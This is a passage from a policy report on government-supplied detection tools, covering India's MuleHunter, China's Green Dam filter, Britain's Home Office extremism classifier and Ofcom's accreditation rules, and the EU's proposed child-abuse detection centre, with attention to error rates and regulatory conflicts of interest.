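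At 20,000 a month, MuleHunter would need almost 14 years to find as many accounts as I4C's registry already held in June 2026. This is only a crude indication of how many mule accounts the tool misses, because the registry covers far more banks and built up over a longer period. But RBIH could use the registry to make a proper estimate. For each bank with MuleHunter, it could take the accounts that victims or the police reported in a given month and calculate the share that the tool had not flagged beforehand. That would be a reasonable estimate of the miss rate, at least for mules that somebody eventually reports. Only flags that came before an account was added to the registry should count, because the tool may now use the registry as an input.

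RBIH may have done this calculation, but the Reserve Bank has refused to release much simpler numbers. When MediaNama used India's Right to Information Act to request the number of mule accounts that banks had identified or acted on through MuleHunter, the Reserve Bank said that it holds the information in a fiduciary capacity, meaning in trust for the banks, and that disclosure could harm competitive interests.

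The second ground is plausible for figures on individual banks, because customers might avoid a bank with thousands of mule accounts, and a bank that searches hard for them would look worse than one that doesn't. The ground makes little sense for a national total, which reveals nothing about any one bank and had appeared in the press a month earlier. It also wouldn't cover the tool's error rates, which describe the work of the Reserve Bank's own subsidiary.

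Kali Charan Singh, a member of the lower house of Parliament, asked how many mule accounts banks had identified and frozen over three years, by bank and by state. The minister's answer described MuleHunter and the advisories but gave no numbers.

The court case and the new directions may incidentally produce better evidence. The Supreme Court asked for figures, by state and by bank, on complaints from people affected by account freezes. From July 2027, banks must record every hold, the reason for it and the date they lifted it, and keep those records for five years. The Reserve Bank could count the holds that ended because the customer had a good explanation, and compare banks that use MuleHunter with those that don't. The comparison would need care, because large public-sector banks adopted the tool first and their customers differ from those of a small private bank.

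### Checking a tool that came from the supervisor

In August 2026 Malhotra, the Reserve Bank's governor, set out seven risks of AI in banking. One was concentration, which he also helps to create by promoting common utilities. The warning was mainly about credit and trading decisions, where similar models can push a whole market the same way. Half of the 53 banks use the same fraud detector, MuleHunter. This is a milder form of concentration, since an alert on a mule account doesn't set off a market panic, but if MuleHunter wrongly flags a customer at one bank, it may do so at other banks too.

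Another of the seven risks was dependence on vendors. Malhotra told banks that their contracts with AI suppliers must include a right to audit, a right to explanation and "a credible exit plan" in case they need to replace the model. A bank can reasonably demand these terms from a software company, but to get them from RBIH it has to negotiate with a subsidiary of the body that inspects it. Malhotra didn't say whether banks using MuleHunter have these rights.

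The general policy behind the speech comes from two documents. A Reserve Bank committee on the Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI (FREE-AI) set out principles and recommendations in 2025 for how banks and other regulated firms should build, deploy and govern AI. The Reserve Bank has since drafted guidelines on managing model risk. Malhotra described this approach as proportionate, because a large bank running its own models differs from a small bank using a vendor's "off-the-shelf product". MuleHunter fits neither case, and Malhotra did not say whether the draft guidelines treat it as a vendor's product, which the bank would have to validate, or as something the Reserve Bank has already vouched for.

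Some of the governor's demands seem to apply to the mule-account detector. Malhotra asked banks to keep an inventory of "every AI system in use" and to test AI systems before deployment and periodically afterwards, and he made no exception for systems from the Reserve Bank.

The draft rules on fraud risk for payments banks are more specific. They require an early-warning system that monitors transactions, with particular attention to mule accounts. The bank must periodically test how well the system works and validate the framework around it as its board's risk committee directs. The draft does not exempt tools supplied by the Reserve Bank. If it becomes final in this form, a payments bank that builds MuleHunter into its early-warning system will be responsible for checking MuleHunter.

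A bank can investigate a random sample of MuleHunter's alerts thoroughly to estimate its precision, and run a competing product on the same accounts to see what each one misses. But it cannot see how MuleHunter performs at other banks, or whether RBIH's latest update made the model worse for groups such as farmers, whose income arrives in a few large payments a year. Only RBIH, or an outside evaluator with access to several banks' results, could evaluate that. RBIH has published no such evaluation on its project page.

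### A new corporation for registry and scores

The Reserve Bank plans to hand part of this work to a separate body, the Indian Digital Payment Intelligence Corporation (IDPIC). IDPIC's chief executive, K Satyanarayana Raju, explained the plan in an interview with Saha (2026), in *RBI Targets Mule Accounts With AI*. IDPIC will first take over a registry of suspects that RBIH set up with MuleHunter's help. Banks enter the details of mule accounts they identify, and other banks can look up a new customer's name before opening an account. A match can lead the bank to make enhanced checks, but it doesn't bar the customer. Six banks had connected to the registry by June 2026.

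The second phase resembles the Hungarian system. RBIH has created a Digital Payment Intelligence Platform that will use AI to rate the payer and the payee of a digital payment as low, medium or high risk during the payment. Each bank's board will decide what to do with the ratings. In Raju's example, a low-risk payment goes through at once, a medium-risk one may go through after a delay, and a high-risk one leads to further checks, such as asking the payee for documents. Raju said that testing was complete and that IDPIC was acquiring the technology. In August Malhotra still called the platform "proposed".

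This only partly separates the builder from the supervisor. RBIH, the Reserve Bank's subsidiary, designed the platform and built its model. IDPIC, rather than RBIH, will run it, and the Reserve Bank will go on inspecting the banks that receive the scores. IDPIC was due to settle the terms of the handover with the Reserve Bank and RBIH. Raju's remarks concern the registry and the scoring platform, and leave open whether MuleHunter itself will move.

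The interview doesn't mention who owns IDPIC. If the banks own it, they can press for fewer false alarms as shareholders, without having to complain to their supervisor, and the Reserve Bank can inspect IDPIC as it would any other payments company. If the Reserve Bank owns it, the arrangement will look much like Hungary's, where the central bank owns GIRO, which runs the system.

The change of operator also leaves a gap for customers. The November directions require a bank to tell customers about a debit hold, give reasons and hear their side. But a payment delayed by a medium rating is not a debit hold, nor is a request for extra papers because a name matched the registry. These customers may never learn that a score or an old entry from another bank was the cause, so they would not know there was anything to correct.

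## China: the Green Dam filter of 2009

The Hungarian and Indian tools run on the computers of banks and a clearing company, but in 2009 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology tried to put a tool on customers' computers. On 19 May it ordered manufacturers to ship a content filter called Green Dam Youth Escort with every personal computer sold in mainland China from 1 July. Nearly 40 million computers had been sold in China the year before, according to the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Chinese Government Requires Censorship Software To Accompany Computers Sold After July 1* (2009).

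The ministry had bought the filter rather than building it. In May 2008 it purchased the software from two companies, Zhengzhou Jinhui, which worked on the image filter, and Beijing Dazheng, which worked on the text filter. *Behind the "Green Dam"* (Chen and Zhu, 2009) gives the price as 41.7 million yuan (about $6.1 million) and criticises the tender, which closed ten days after the ministry announced it. The ministry itself wrote the rule, chose the product, vouched for it and monitored compliance. In its order, which the same US commission translated as *Circular Regarding the Pre-Installation of Green Browsing Filter Software on Computers* (2009), the ministry claimed that "comprehensive testing" and pilots had shown that the software filtered harmful words and images effectively, but it didn't mention any security testing.

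Manufacturers could put Green Dam on the hard drive or on a CD in the box, and had to report monthly how many copies they had shipped. The only penalty in the order was an instruction to correct violations. Buyers did not have to use the filter and could remove it. But the OpenNet Initiative's *China's Green Dam*, a study by researchers who track internet censorship, pointed out that many people never change what comes with a new computer.

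Low uptake of a free filter that Australia had offered households supported a case for some compulsion. People downloaded or ordered only 137,000 copies in a country with more than six million internet subscribers. American law made filters a condition of federal funding for schools and libraries, but let each choose among competing products. The OpenNet Initiative knew of no other country that had required one company's program on computers for individual use.

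### Garfield, roast pork and the letter "e"

Green Dam checked pictures, text and web addresses. According to *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System* (2009), by Wolchok, Yao and Halderman of the University of Michigan, the image filter reportedly looked for large areas of skin colour and made an exception for close-ups of faces. The three computer scientists found that Green Dam used parts of OpenCV, a free image-recognition package.

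Skin colour is a poor sign of pornography. The Independent's *China's internet porn filter* describes a trial in which Green Dam blocked a poster of the orange cartoon cat Garfield, dishes of cooked pork and a close-up of Johnny Depp's face, which the filter's exception for faces should have let through. A Chinese user quoted in Global Voices' *China* (2009) said it had blocked a photograph of a pig. The filter also missed a great deal of pornography. The OpenNet Initiative researchers browsed many pornographic sites, and the only picture they saw it block was a face in a news article. A Hong Kong study, *An Analysis of the Green Dam Youth Escort Software* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2010), found that the filter tended to catch pornographic images with light skin tones and miss those with dark ones.

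These examples don't show how often the filter made mistakes, because people who test a filter for fun look for absurd mistakes and share the best ones. Li and colleagues saw both false alarms and misses but obtained no meaningful statistics on either.

The text filter compared what people typed with lists of banned words. When it found a match, it closed the program they were typing in, and any unsaved work was lost. Sometimes the program closed only after a delay, which would have made the cause hard to guess. One teacher spent a long time working out why a document kept shutting down. It contained an exam question about pupils playing a "touch-ball game", and the banned words included "touch" and "play". Yet the filter did nothing when The Independent's tester typed a string of explicit words.

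The lists also covered politics, including the 1989 Tiananmen massacre and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Chen and Zhu repeat a count from the Epoch Times of 2,700 words related to pornography and 6,500 related to politics. The newspaper has ties to Falun Gong, so the exact numbers may be unreliable, but the Michigan, OpenNet and Hong Kong teams all found political filtering. Parents could not see or edit these lists.

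The text filter also checked the browser's address bar, where autocomplete caused the oddest errors the OpenNet Initiative found. If someone had once tried to open epochtimes.com, the browser might suggest that address the next time anyone on that computer typed "e", and Green Dam would then close every open window. Few users would have connected this with a site that a family member had tried to open weeks before.

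The third filter blocked web addresses that matched its lists. The settings included options for parents to block or unblock particular sites, but the OpenNet Initiative researchers could not get either to work. An update in mid-June made Green Dam worse at its official purpose. The researchers found that the new version no longer blocked any of the first page of Google results for "sex", while the political filtering was largely unchanged. They thought this was probably a mistake. The likely cause is that the update switched off several lists of blocked addresses that appeared to come from an American competitor, and the developers' own list did not make up for the loss.

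### Twelve hours of testing

Green Dam was free to download, so the Michigan team could examine it without permission. They studied version 3.17 and published their findings on 11 June, two days after the ministry posted its order online. They found two serious security flaws in less than 12 hours of testing. The first, in the code that checked web addresses, allowed any website a user visited to take control of the computer. A criminal could then steal private data or use the machine to send spam. The second, in the way the program read updates to its lists, allowed the developer, or anyone who could impersonate the developer's server, to install malicious software.

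By 13 June, Jinhui had released a version that fixed the first flaw. Wolchok and colleagues took just over an hour to find another in the new version that also let any website take over the computer. They credited the developers for their speed, but thought the whole program relied on unsafe programming techniques and would need extensive rewriting, which Jinhui could hardly finish in the 12 days left before the deadline.

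Jinhui released the fix without announcing it or changing the version number. The fix reached only people who downloaded a fresh copy, not existing users who relied on the program's own updates. A manufacturer with a stock of CDs marked 3.17 could not have told from the version number whether they contained the old program or the new one.

Any filter can have bugs like these, but the ministry's order would have put them on tens of millions of computers within a year or so. The OpenNet Initiative warned that this "ensures an enormous pool of victims". If Jinhui had sold Green Dam in shops, the bugs would have endangered only its customers, who could have switched to another product. Popular commercial programs also spread bugs widely, but they usually become popular gradually, and their makers learn to handle security problems on the way. Jinhui and Dazheng reportedly had little or no experience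 of supporting software on that scale. A company with a guaranteed market also has less reason to improve its product.

Outsiders found the flaws because they could obtain the program. Besides the Michigan team, the OpenNet researchers, a Hong Kong security association and several anonymous Chinese testers examined it within weeks. Access also let outsiders test critics' fear that Green Dam secretly sent users' data to the authorities. Li and colleagues monitored its network traffic for four 24-hour periods and found no sign of this. The program did save a picture of the screen every three minutes on the user's own computer, however, and a later update could have changed its behaviour. No outsider can run such tests on Hungary's fraud scores or MuleHunter. Keeping those systems closed is reasonable, since fraudsters could use a copy to practise, but it means that someone else has to do the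 testing that the Michigan team did uninvited.

### The ministry backs down

The government ordered Jinhui to fix the security flaws, China Daily reported on 15 June. On 30 June, a day before the deadline, the ministry postponed the requirement. Its spokesperson explained that companies had complained of a heavy workload and too little time, according to the US commission's *Chinese Government Delays Pre-Installation of Censorship Software on Computers Sold in China*.

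That was true as far as it went. Foreign manufacturers had had about six weeks' notice at most, and said they could not test the software properly. They also worried that they would be liable if the government used it to invade customers' privacy, according to Scientific American's *Flood of objections to China's Internet policing holds back Green Dam software*. But the ministry was under pressure from several other directions:

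- More than four in five respondents to polls on four large Chinese web portals said they would not use Green Dam or would uninstall it. People who answer such polls choose themselves, but even the state-run China Daily published editorials against the requirement.
- Two Chinese law professors argued that the order broke a law against officials making people buy from a supplier the government has picked. Two Beijing lawyers filed requests for information about the purchase.
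- On 24 June the US commerce secretary and trade representative published a letter asking China to revoke the order, which they suggested might break world trade rules. Twenty-two foreign chambers of commerce and trade groups appealed to Premier Wen Jiabao.
- The finance ministry, which the order names as a joint buyer, declared on the same day that it had taken no part in the purchase. Chen and Zhu concluded that Green Dam was largely one ministry's project and lacked the support of the government as a whole.

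It is hard to say which of these mattered most. The published flaws probably had a disproportionate effect, because they strengthened everyone else's objections. A Chinese newspaper could criticise bad software more safely than censorship, and the American officials could call the program "technically flawed" without arguing about what China may censor. The split within the government may have mattered just as much, since a ministry with the full support of China's leaders could have waited for a better version.

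State media reported that Lenovo, Haier and other large Chinese manufacturers would keep installing the filter despite the postponement, some with a notice that they were not responsible for any damage it caused (Scientific American, *Green Dam Web filter delayed, but not dropped*). On 13 August the minister, Li Yizhong, left the choice to consumers. He called the order "not thoughtful enough" (Wang, 2009, *PC makers, consumers relieved*) and said the idea that every new computer had to have Green Dam was "a misunderstanding" caused by poor drafting (Mail & Guardian, 2009, *China drops Green Dam web-filtering system*). The order had left doubt about whether a CD in the box was enough, because it also called for a backup copy on the computer itself, but it had covered all new computers, not only those meant for schools or children.

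Schools, internet cafés and other public places still had to install Green Dam. *When playing victim cybersitter shoots* (2010), a blog post, cites a BBC report that by July 2010 the government had stopped funding the filter and the development team had closed. If so, any school still running it had a program with a record of serious security flaws and nobody to fix it.

### The manufacturers in court

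The American competitor was Solid Oak Software, an eight-person family firm in Santa Barbara, California, that sold the parental filter CYBERsitter. The evidence of copying was strong. Several of Green Dam's lists of blocked addresses matched CYBERsitter's, and one of its configuration files pointed to download addresses on CYBERsitter's website. The Michigan team also found a 2004 CYBERsitter news bulletin in the program, which they guessed the developers had included by accident. Li and colleagues later decoded the files that Jinhui removed in June and confirmed that all but three were associated with CYBERsitter. Jinhui's founder denied copying anything.

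In January 2010 Solid Oak sued the Chinese government, the two developers and seven computer makers, including Sony, Lenovo, Acer and Haier, for $2.2 billion. It accused Haier of knowingly distributing the stolen code, but not of stealing it. Solid Oak had warned Haier about the copied code by letter in August 2009. Haier replied that it made its computers "in strict accordance with laws and policies of China" and had acquired Green Dam legitimately. Both letters appear in a California federal court's August 2011 order in *CYBERSITTER, LLC v. People's Republic of China*.

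The dates weaken Haier's answer. The ministry suspended the requirement on 30 June 2009, before it took effect, but Lenovo, Acer and Sony kept distributing Green Dam until September, according to CIO's *CyberSitter files lawsuit against China over Green Dam*. For most of that time they were shipping software the ministry wanted but did not strictly require. A manufacturer that depends on a ministry's goodwill may see little difference between what the ministry wants and what it requires, for the reasons Parrillo's American bankers gave, but a foreign court may well see one. The notices some manufacturers put in the box would not have helped either, because a warning to the buyer doesn't affect the rights of the company whose code is on the disk.

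Haier also argued in court that the case could not go ahead without the Chinese government, and that the government was immune from being sued in the United States. The judge rejected this argument because American law removes a foreign state's immunity for commercial activity. Buying a software licence and passing the program on to manufacturers counts as commercial because a private company could do it, whatever the government's purpose. This suggests that a government takes on more legal risk when it supplies a tool than when it only orders firms to have one, since only a state can issue such an order.

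The ruling decided where Solid Oak could sue and whom, but not whether anyone had broken the law. In making it, the judge assumed that Solid Oak's allegations were true. Sony had settled in July 2011, and Lenovo and other manufacturers followed in February 2012, according to Law360's *CYBERsitter, LLC v. The People's Republic of China et al*. The sum is secret. The Chinese government never filed a defence and took no part in the settlement, according to the Daily Herald's *China mafia-style hack attack drives California firm to brink*, and the court dismissed the case two months later. No court therefore decided whether a manufacturer could use the ministry's order as a defence.

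## Britain and the European Union: state-supplied detectors of illegal content

In February 2018 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, announced an AI tool that recognises propaganda videos made by Islamic State. The Home Office had paid a private company for the software, as the Chinese ministry behind Green Dam had done, but unlike that ministry it published error rates and left platforms free to ignore the tool.

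ASI Data Science, a London company later renamed Faculty, built the classifier for £600,000, according to Flood (2018). The company trained it on more than 1,000 Daesh videos, and it analyses sound and pictures. A platform could run it during upload and stop a video before anyone saw it. The Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online* (2018) reported that most links to Daesh propaganda spread within two hours of a video's release, which is why speed matters.

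The tool was aimed at small platforms. Many of the largest technology companies had already built detectors for their own sites, but Daesh supporters used more than 400 platforms in 2017, 145 of them new in the second half of the year. The cost argument for MuleHunter is stronger here, because a propagandist can move to whichever site has no filter. But the offer was vaguer than the headlines suggested. The Home Office promised to share "the methodology behind the new model" with smaller companies, and a company with few engineers may struggle to build a working detector from a methodology.

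Flood reports that Amber Rudd, then home secretary, told the BBC while promoting the tool in Silicon Valley that the government might make its use compulsory by law. The Home Office did not supervise the platforms, and Britain had no online safety regulator yet, so a platform that declined to use the tool faced only the possibility of such a law. Parliament never required this tool by law. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets a regulator order platforms to use detectors from any developer, provided the detectors meet certain standards. It is unclear how many platforms adopted the tool. Neither the Home Office's announcement nor the developer's own account names a platform that did.

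### Fifty false alarms in a million

The Home Office claimed that the tool detects 94% of Daesh propaganda "with 99.995% accuracy". Faculty's *Flagging extremist content online* (2018) defines the 94% as the share of extremist files that the tool flags, so its miss rate is 6%. The 99.995% is the share of harmless files that it lets through, not the share of alerts that are correct, so its false alarm rate is 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

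The tool's precision depends on how many Daesh videos there are to find, so neither figure gives it. The table shows what those rates would produce among a million videos.

| Daesh videos in the million | Hits | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94 | about 50 | about 65% |
| 10 | about 9 | about 50 | about 16% |
| 1 | at most 1 | about 50 | at most 2% |

The Home Office's own example belongs near the bottom of the table. The department reported that if the tool analysed a million randomly selected videos, only 50 would need human review. That figure covers only false alarms, so it is right only if the million contains hardly any Daesh videos, in which case nearly everything the tool flags is harmless.

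The example is still reassuring about workload. Faculty calculated that a site with five million uploads a day would get 250 false alarms, which a single analyst could screen. That leaves under two minutes per video in an eight-hour day, which is tight but probably feasible. A platform with 10,000 uploads a day would get one false alarm every two days. At that rate, it hardly matters to the platform if most alerts are wrong, as long as somebody checks each flagged video before deleting it.

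The 0.005% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on so few errors. ASI tested the model on about 100,000 files that it had not used in training. Even if nearly all of them were harmless, a rate of one in 20,000 means only about five false alarms, so the true rate could plausibly be a third of the published figure or more than double it. ASI also chose the threshold using the results on those same files, which tends to make a model look slightly more accurate than it is.

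An average rate also doesn't show who gets the false alarms. A news report that includes a clip of Daesh footage is surely more likely to set off the classifier than a cooking video. The errors would then fall mostly on journalists, researchers and people documenting war crimes, whose false-alarm rate could be much higher than one in 20,000. Faculty's account doesn't break the errors down by type of uploader, and neither it nor the Home Office's announcement mentions an outside evaluation.

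### Ofcom's power to order a detector

Section 121 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a platform or search engine to use "accredited technology" to find terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse content. Ofcom calls this order a technology notice. A notice can cover both public posts and private messages for child abuse content, but only public posts for terrorism content.

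A technology counts as accredited when Ofcom, or a body that Ofcom appoints, finds that it meets minimum standards of accuracy, whether or not the state built it. A minister approves and publishes those standards after taking Ofcom's advice. If no suitable tool exists, Ofcom can instead order a company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find one that meets the standards, though only for child abuse content.

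The Act sets out what Ofcom must do before and after it orders a company to use an accredited tool:

1. Ofcom appoints an expert, whom the Act calls a skilled person, to report on whether a notice is justified and what it might require.
2. It considers whether a notice would be necessary and proportionate. It must look at how much illegal content the service carries, what the company already does about it, the risks to free expression, privacy and journalism, and whether something less intrusive would work.
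3. It sends the company a warning notice that summarises the expert's report and identifies the technology it has in mind. The company then has a period in which to respond.
4. It issues the notice, with reasons. The notice specifies the technology and how to implement it, and can last up to 36 months. The company can appeal.
5. Before the notice expires, Ofcom reviews how far the company used the tool and how effective it was.

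Section 121 makes the regulator justify a tool for one service at a time, so a service can argue that the tool is wrong for it. A Hungarian bank has no comparable chance to object that the central fraud filter doesn't suit its customers, because parliament imposed the filter on every bank at once.

Companies have less protection when Ofcom issues a further notice. Ofcom must consult the company after its review, but it does not need a new expert's report or a new warning. A tool that was the best available at the time of the first notice may be obsolete three years later, so a fresh expert opinion would be useful before the second.

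The Act also shortens the list of factors Ofcom must consider when it orders a company to develop a tool. The shorter list omits free expression, privacy law, journalism and less intrusive alternatives, although the order must still be necessary and proportionate. This is partly understandable, since nobody can assess how a program that does not exist would affect privacy. But the company may spend a great deal on building the tool before anyone has to consider its privacy effects in detail.

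Encrypted messaging is the hardest case. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so a detector would have to run on their phones, before the app encrypts the message or after it decrypts it, which is called client-side scanning. A notice obliges a company to make whatever design changes the tool needs to work effectively, which on its face could include adding client-side scanning. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Ofcom said it has no power under the Act to regulate devices, but left the question of client-side scanning to section 121 instead of ruling it out.

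### How a tool passes

Ofcom was still preparing to use the power throughout 2025, according to its *Annual Report on Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* for that year. The government published the *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* on 4 September 2026. Martin reports that by mid-November Ofcom had not announced that any tool had met the standards. Ofcom therefore could not yet order a platform to use an accredited detector, three years after the Act became law.

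Under Ofcom's draft *Minimum Standards of Accuracy in the Detection of Terrorism and CSEA Content* (2026), which it published in May with its advice to the minister, a developer answers questions and submits evidence on 16 objectives. The draft groups these under four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. Assessors give each answer five points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, one point if it has notable limitations, and none otherwise. They then convert the points to a score out of 100. The draft sets no numerical requirement for accuracy itself, such as a maximum false alarm rate.

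| What the assessors score | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| The objective on performance metrics, including the false alarm rate | 80 |
| Each of the other 15 objectives | 40 |
| Each of the four principles | 60 |
| Overall score, a weighted average of the four principles | 60 |

The last pass mark is redundant because any tool that scores at least 60 on each of the four principles will also average at least 60 overall, whatever the weights.

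The minimum score of 40 is also lenient. If an objective had five questions, a developer could pass it with full marks on two and no marks on the other three, provided it made up the points elsewhere under the same principle. The objective on performance metrics is much stricter. If it had five questions, a developer would need full marks on at least four.

The scores mostly measure the quality of the evidence, and only indirectly the tool's accuracy. A developer that thoroughly documents a mediocre false alarm rate could score higher than one that poorly documents an excellent rate. The draft requires results showing that the tool can detect the content and is suitable for the setting it was designed for, but "suitable" leaves a lot to the assessors' judgement.

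There is a reasonable case for leaving a maximum false alarm rate out of the standards. A rate of 1% would produce 50,000 false alarms a day on a site with five million daily uploads and ten on a forum with 1,000 daily posts. No single ceiling suits both, and Ofcom can consider the particular service when it decides on a notice. However, the standards could have set different ceilings for services of different sizes, which would give developers a target and let outsiders check whether a tool had met it.

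Ofcom also rejected mandatory independent testing in favour of an audit of the developer's evidence, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). A competent auditor reading ASI's figures from 2018 would ask how many false alarms the 0.005% was based on and whether the test files included news reports. Such questions are very useful, but an auditor who only reads documents depends on what the developer chose to test. The Michigan researchers, by contrast, found Green Dam's security flaws by testing the program itself.

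Possessing child abuse images is generally a crime, so some developers build detection tools without seeing the material. Under the draft, these developers can ask Ofcom to excuse them from providing evidence on human checking of the results, bias and data processing, and Ofcom then leaves those questions out of the score. Without this exemption, good tools might fail for reasons beyond their developers' control. But with it, Ofcom may ask fewer questions about errors in tools whose errors are especially hard to inspect.

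Even a sound test may not predict how the tool performs on a given platform. Ofcom's summary of responses to its consultation records a concern that outside developers may be unable to test a tool on the service that will have to use it, and that the tool may work less well on older and cheaper devices. The expert's report would be the natural place to identify these problems before Ofcom imposes the tool.

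According to the draft, accreditation only makes a tool eligible for a notice and is not an endorsement. Companies may well treat it as one, for the same reason that an Indian bank may find MuleHunter the safer choice.

Ofcom has regulated public content more directly, through rules it finalised on 16 November 2026. If Parliament approves them, the rules will take effect in February 2027 and require large platforms to use tools that detect child abuse images in what users share publicly, including images nobody has catalogued before. Martin describes the rules as requiring a kind of tool, not a particular product. Ofcom dropped a similar plan for detecting fraud because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for child abuse images. Technology notices may therefore matter mainly for private messages, where the rules don't require such scanning and mistakes intrude more on people's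 lives.

### The EU Centre and its own errors

In the EU, by contrast, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (May 2022) would require online services to detect, report, remove and block child sexual abuse material. A new agency, the EU Centre, would help them do it. Critics call the proposal "chat control".

The Centre would maintain databases of indicators that services must use when they are obliged to scan, according to European Sources Online's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down rules*. For a known image, an indicator is typically a digital fingerprint that lets software recognise a copy. The Centre would also give services free detection software and review their reports so that mistaken ones don't reach the police, according to eucrim's *Controversial Proposal on Combating Child Sexual Abuse Online*. National authorities,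 rather than the Centre, would supervise the services.

Suppose a father sends his sister a photograph of his toddler in the bath, and the messaging service uses the Centre's software. The software flags the photograph as probable abuse, and the service reports it to the Centre. An employee there looks at the photograph, sees that it isn't abuse and discards the report without passing it to the police.

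The Centre is reviewing its own work when it judges reports from software it supplied. This matters little for a single photograph, because an employee can see that the picture is innocent whoever provided the software. The conflict of interest arises when the Centre works out how often the software is wrong. If 40 of every 100 reports from its own software were wrong, the Centre would be the first to know and would have an obvious reason not to publicise the figure. It would also review reports from competing products, so it could make its own look better by comparison.

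The Centre's information would also be incomplete, because services report only what their tools flag. The Centre could work out each tool's precision but not its miss rate, which matters most to children whose abuse goes undetected.

According to Agence Europe, the proposal lets services choose their technology, so a large company could keep its existing detectors instead of using the Centre's software. A small company would probably take the free software, particularly because the Centre will also read its reports. Services that chose other software would still rely on the Centre's databases. If the Centre listed an innocent picture by mistake, every tool using that entry would flag copies of it, and the Centre would then review the reports caused by its own error.

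The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor raised a more basic objection in a joint opinion in July 2022, warning that the proposal could lead to general, indiscriminate scanning of almost all kinds of electronic communication. They considered that scanning private messages for new images or for grooming (an adult approaching a child online to abuse them) went beyond what was necessary and proportionate, partly because the tools made too many mistakes.

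The Commission answered by pointing to the proposal's safeguards. A court or an independent national authority would have to find a significant risk on the service before issuing a detection order, and each order would expire. These conditions limit which services have to scan and for how long. They do much less for the users of a service that receives an order, since the software would examine the messages of people nobody suspects of anything. The Centre's review helps these users only in part, because it would keep the father in the example from being reported to the police only after a stranger at an EU agency had seen the image of his child in the bath.

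### Voluntary and broad, or compulsory and narrow

EU privacy law generally forbids services from scanning private messages. Since 2021, a temporary exemption has let them scan voluntarily for child abuse, as Quintel (2022) explains in *The Commission Proposal on Combatting Child Sexual Abuse*. The exemption lapsed in the spring of 2026. The EU revived it in July until 3 April 2028, excluding end-to-end encrypted messages, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control negotiations* (2026).

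The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its negotiating position on the permanent law on 26 November 2025. The position dropped the explicit obligation to scan private messages. *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a critic, Ken Macon, who argues that the text replaces the obligation with indirect pressure, because it rewards or penalises services according to whether they agree to scan. If he is right, services are about as free to refuse scanning as American banks are to ignore guidance.

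The Council now wants to delete compulsory detection orders and let services scan voluntarily. The European Parliament, although more worried about surveillance, wants to keep the orders but target them as narrowly as possible (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). The Council fears that services would find less abuse than they do now if they could search only particular users' accounts. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, argues that any text allowing mass surveillance would fail in court (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*).

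They also disagree about what tools may look for. At least nine governments want services to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming, according to the anoni.net community's summary of a German diplomatic cable of 18 November. Spain's representative argued that civil society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. That shows how much material is circulating, but TikTok is largely public, and scanning public content is much less controversial than scanning private messages.

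Parliament wants to limit voluntary searches to known images in the EU Centre's database, and to let services scan only if they connect to it. Most services currently rely on a database run by NCMEC, an American child protection organisation. Parliament's version would make every service that scans in the EU dependent on a single public tool. That tool would be simpler, because it would only match pictures against confirmed images. Matching leaves much less room for error than using a model to judge whether an unfamiliar picture shows abuse, and the father's photograph would almost certainly not be flagged. But matching misses every image that hasn't been catalogued yet, including those of ongoing abuse.

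The Centre is now among the less disputed parts of the law. The negotiators agreed on its tasks at the end of September. They plan to let it search public content on its own initiative for known and new material, so it would run detectors as well as supply them.

Another idea in the talks would require services that scan private content to submit "search plans", apparently describing their technology and their safeguards against errors. Germany's negotiators were unsure what the term meant. If the plans survive, somebody will have to decide whether each service's safeguards are good enough. The Centre would have the expertise, but it would also supply some of the software in the plans.

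Negotiators have provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted messages from the permanent law too. The other questions were unresolved at the start of December 2026, and the next round of talks was due on 8 December.

### Building, accrediting or offering a default

| | Home Office classifier | Ofcom's technology notices | EU Centre, as proposed in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the tool | The Home Office, through ASI | Any developer | The Centre, or any other supplier |
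| Who checks it | ASI tested its own model | Ofcom or its appointee audits the developer's evidence | The Centre reviews the reports that tools produce |
| Who chooses it | The platform | Ofcom | The service, though it must use the Centre's indicators |
| Degree of compulsion | Offered | Required, once Ofcom issues a notice | Scanning required under an order, software only offered |

Ofcom, the British regulator, has a clearer separation of roles than the EU Centre. It has no product of its own to defend, so it can reject a bad detector without embarrassment. It loses some of that freedom once it has issued a notice, because when it later reviews how well the tool worked, it is also reviewing its own decision to impose it. But this conflict is much smaller than the EU Centre's.

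In return, a British platform has less choice, because a notice specifies the technology, whereas a European service could reject the Centre's software and buy something better. A law could instead let companies choose any tool from an accredited list, which would keep the independent check and still give developers a reason to compete. This would only work if several tools were accredited. With only one, companies would have no choice, and its developer would have a guaranteed market, as Green Dam's makers did.

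Accreditation also doesn't address cost, which was the reason for the 2018 classifier. Somebody still has to build the detector, and a small platform that receives a notice may have to pay for it. When Ofcom orders a company to develop a tool, it must consider the company's size and capacity when setting deadlines, but the Act's provisions on notices don't provide free software. The Home Office's offer or the EU Centre's would be more useful to a video site with ten employees than accreditation of another company's product.

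The EU could keep the free software and still remove much of the conflict by making the Centre publish, for each tool, how many reports it received and how many its staff rejected. The Centre would need those records for its work anyway, and services could use them to judge the software before installing it. To estimate how many abuse images the tools miss, a separate body with legal permission to hold such images would have to run the tools on confirmed examples that their developers had never used.

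## United States: regulators' own models in bank and mortgage stress tests

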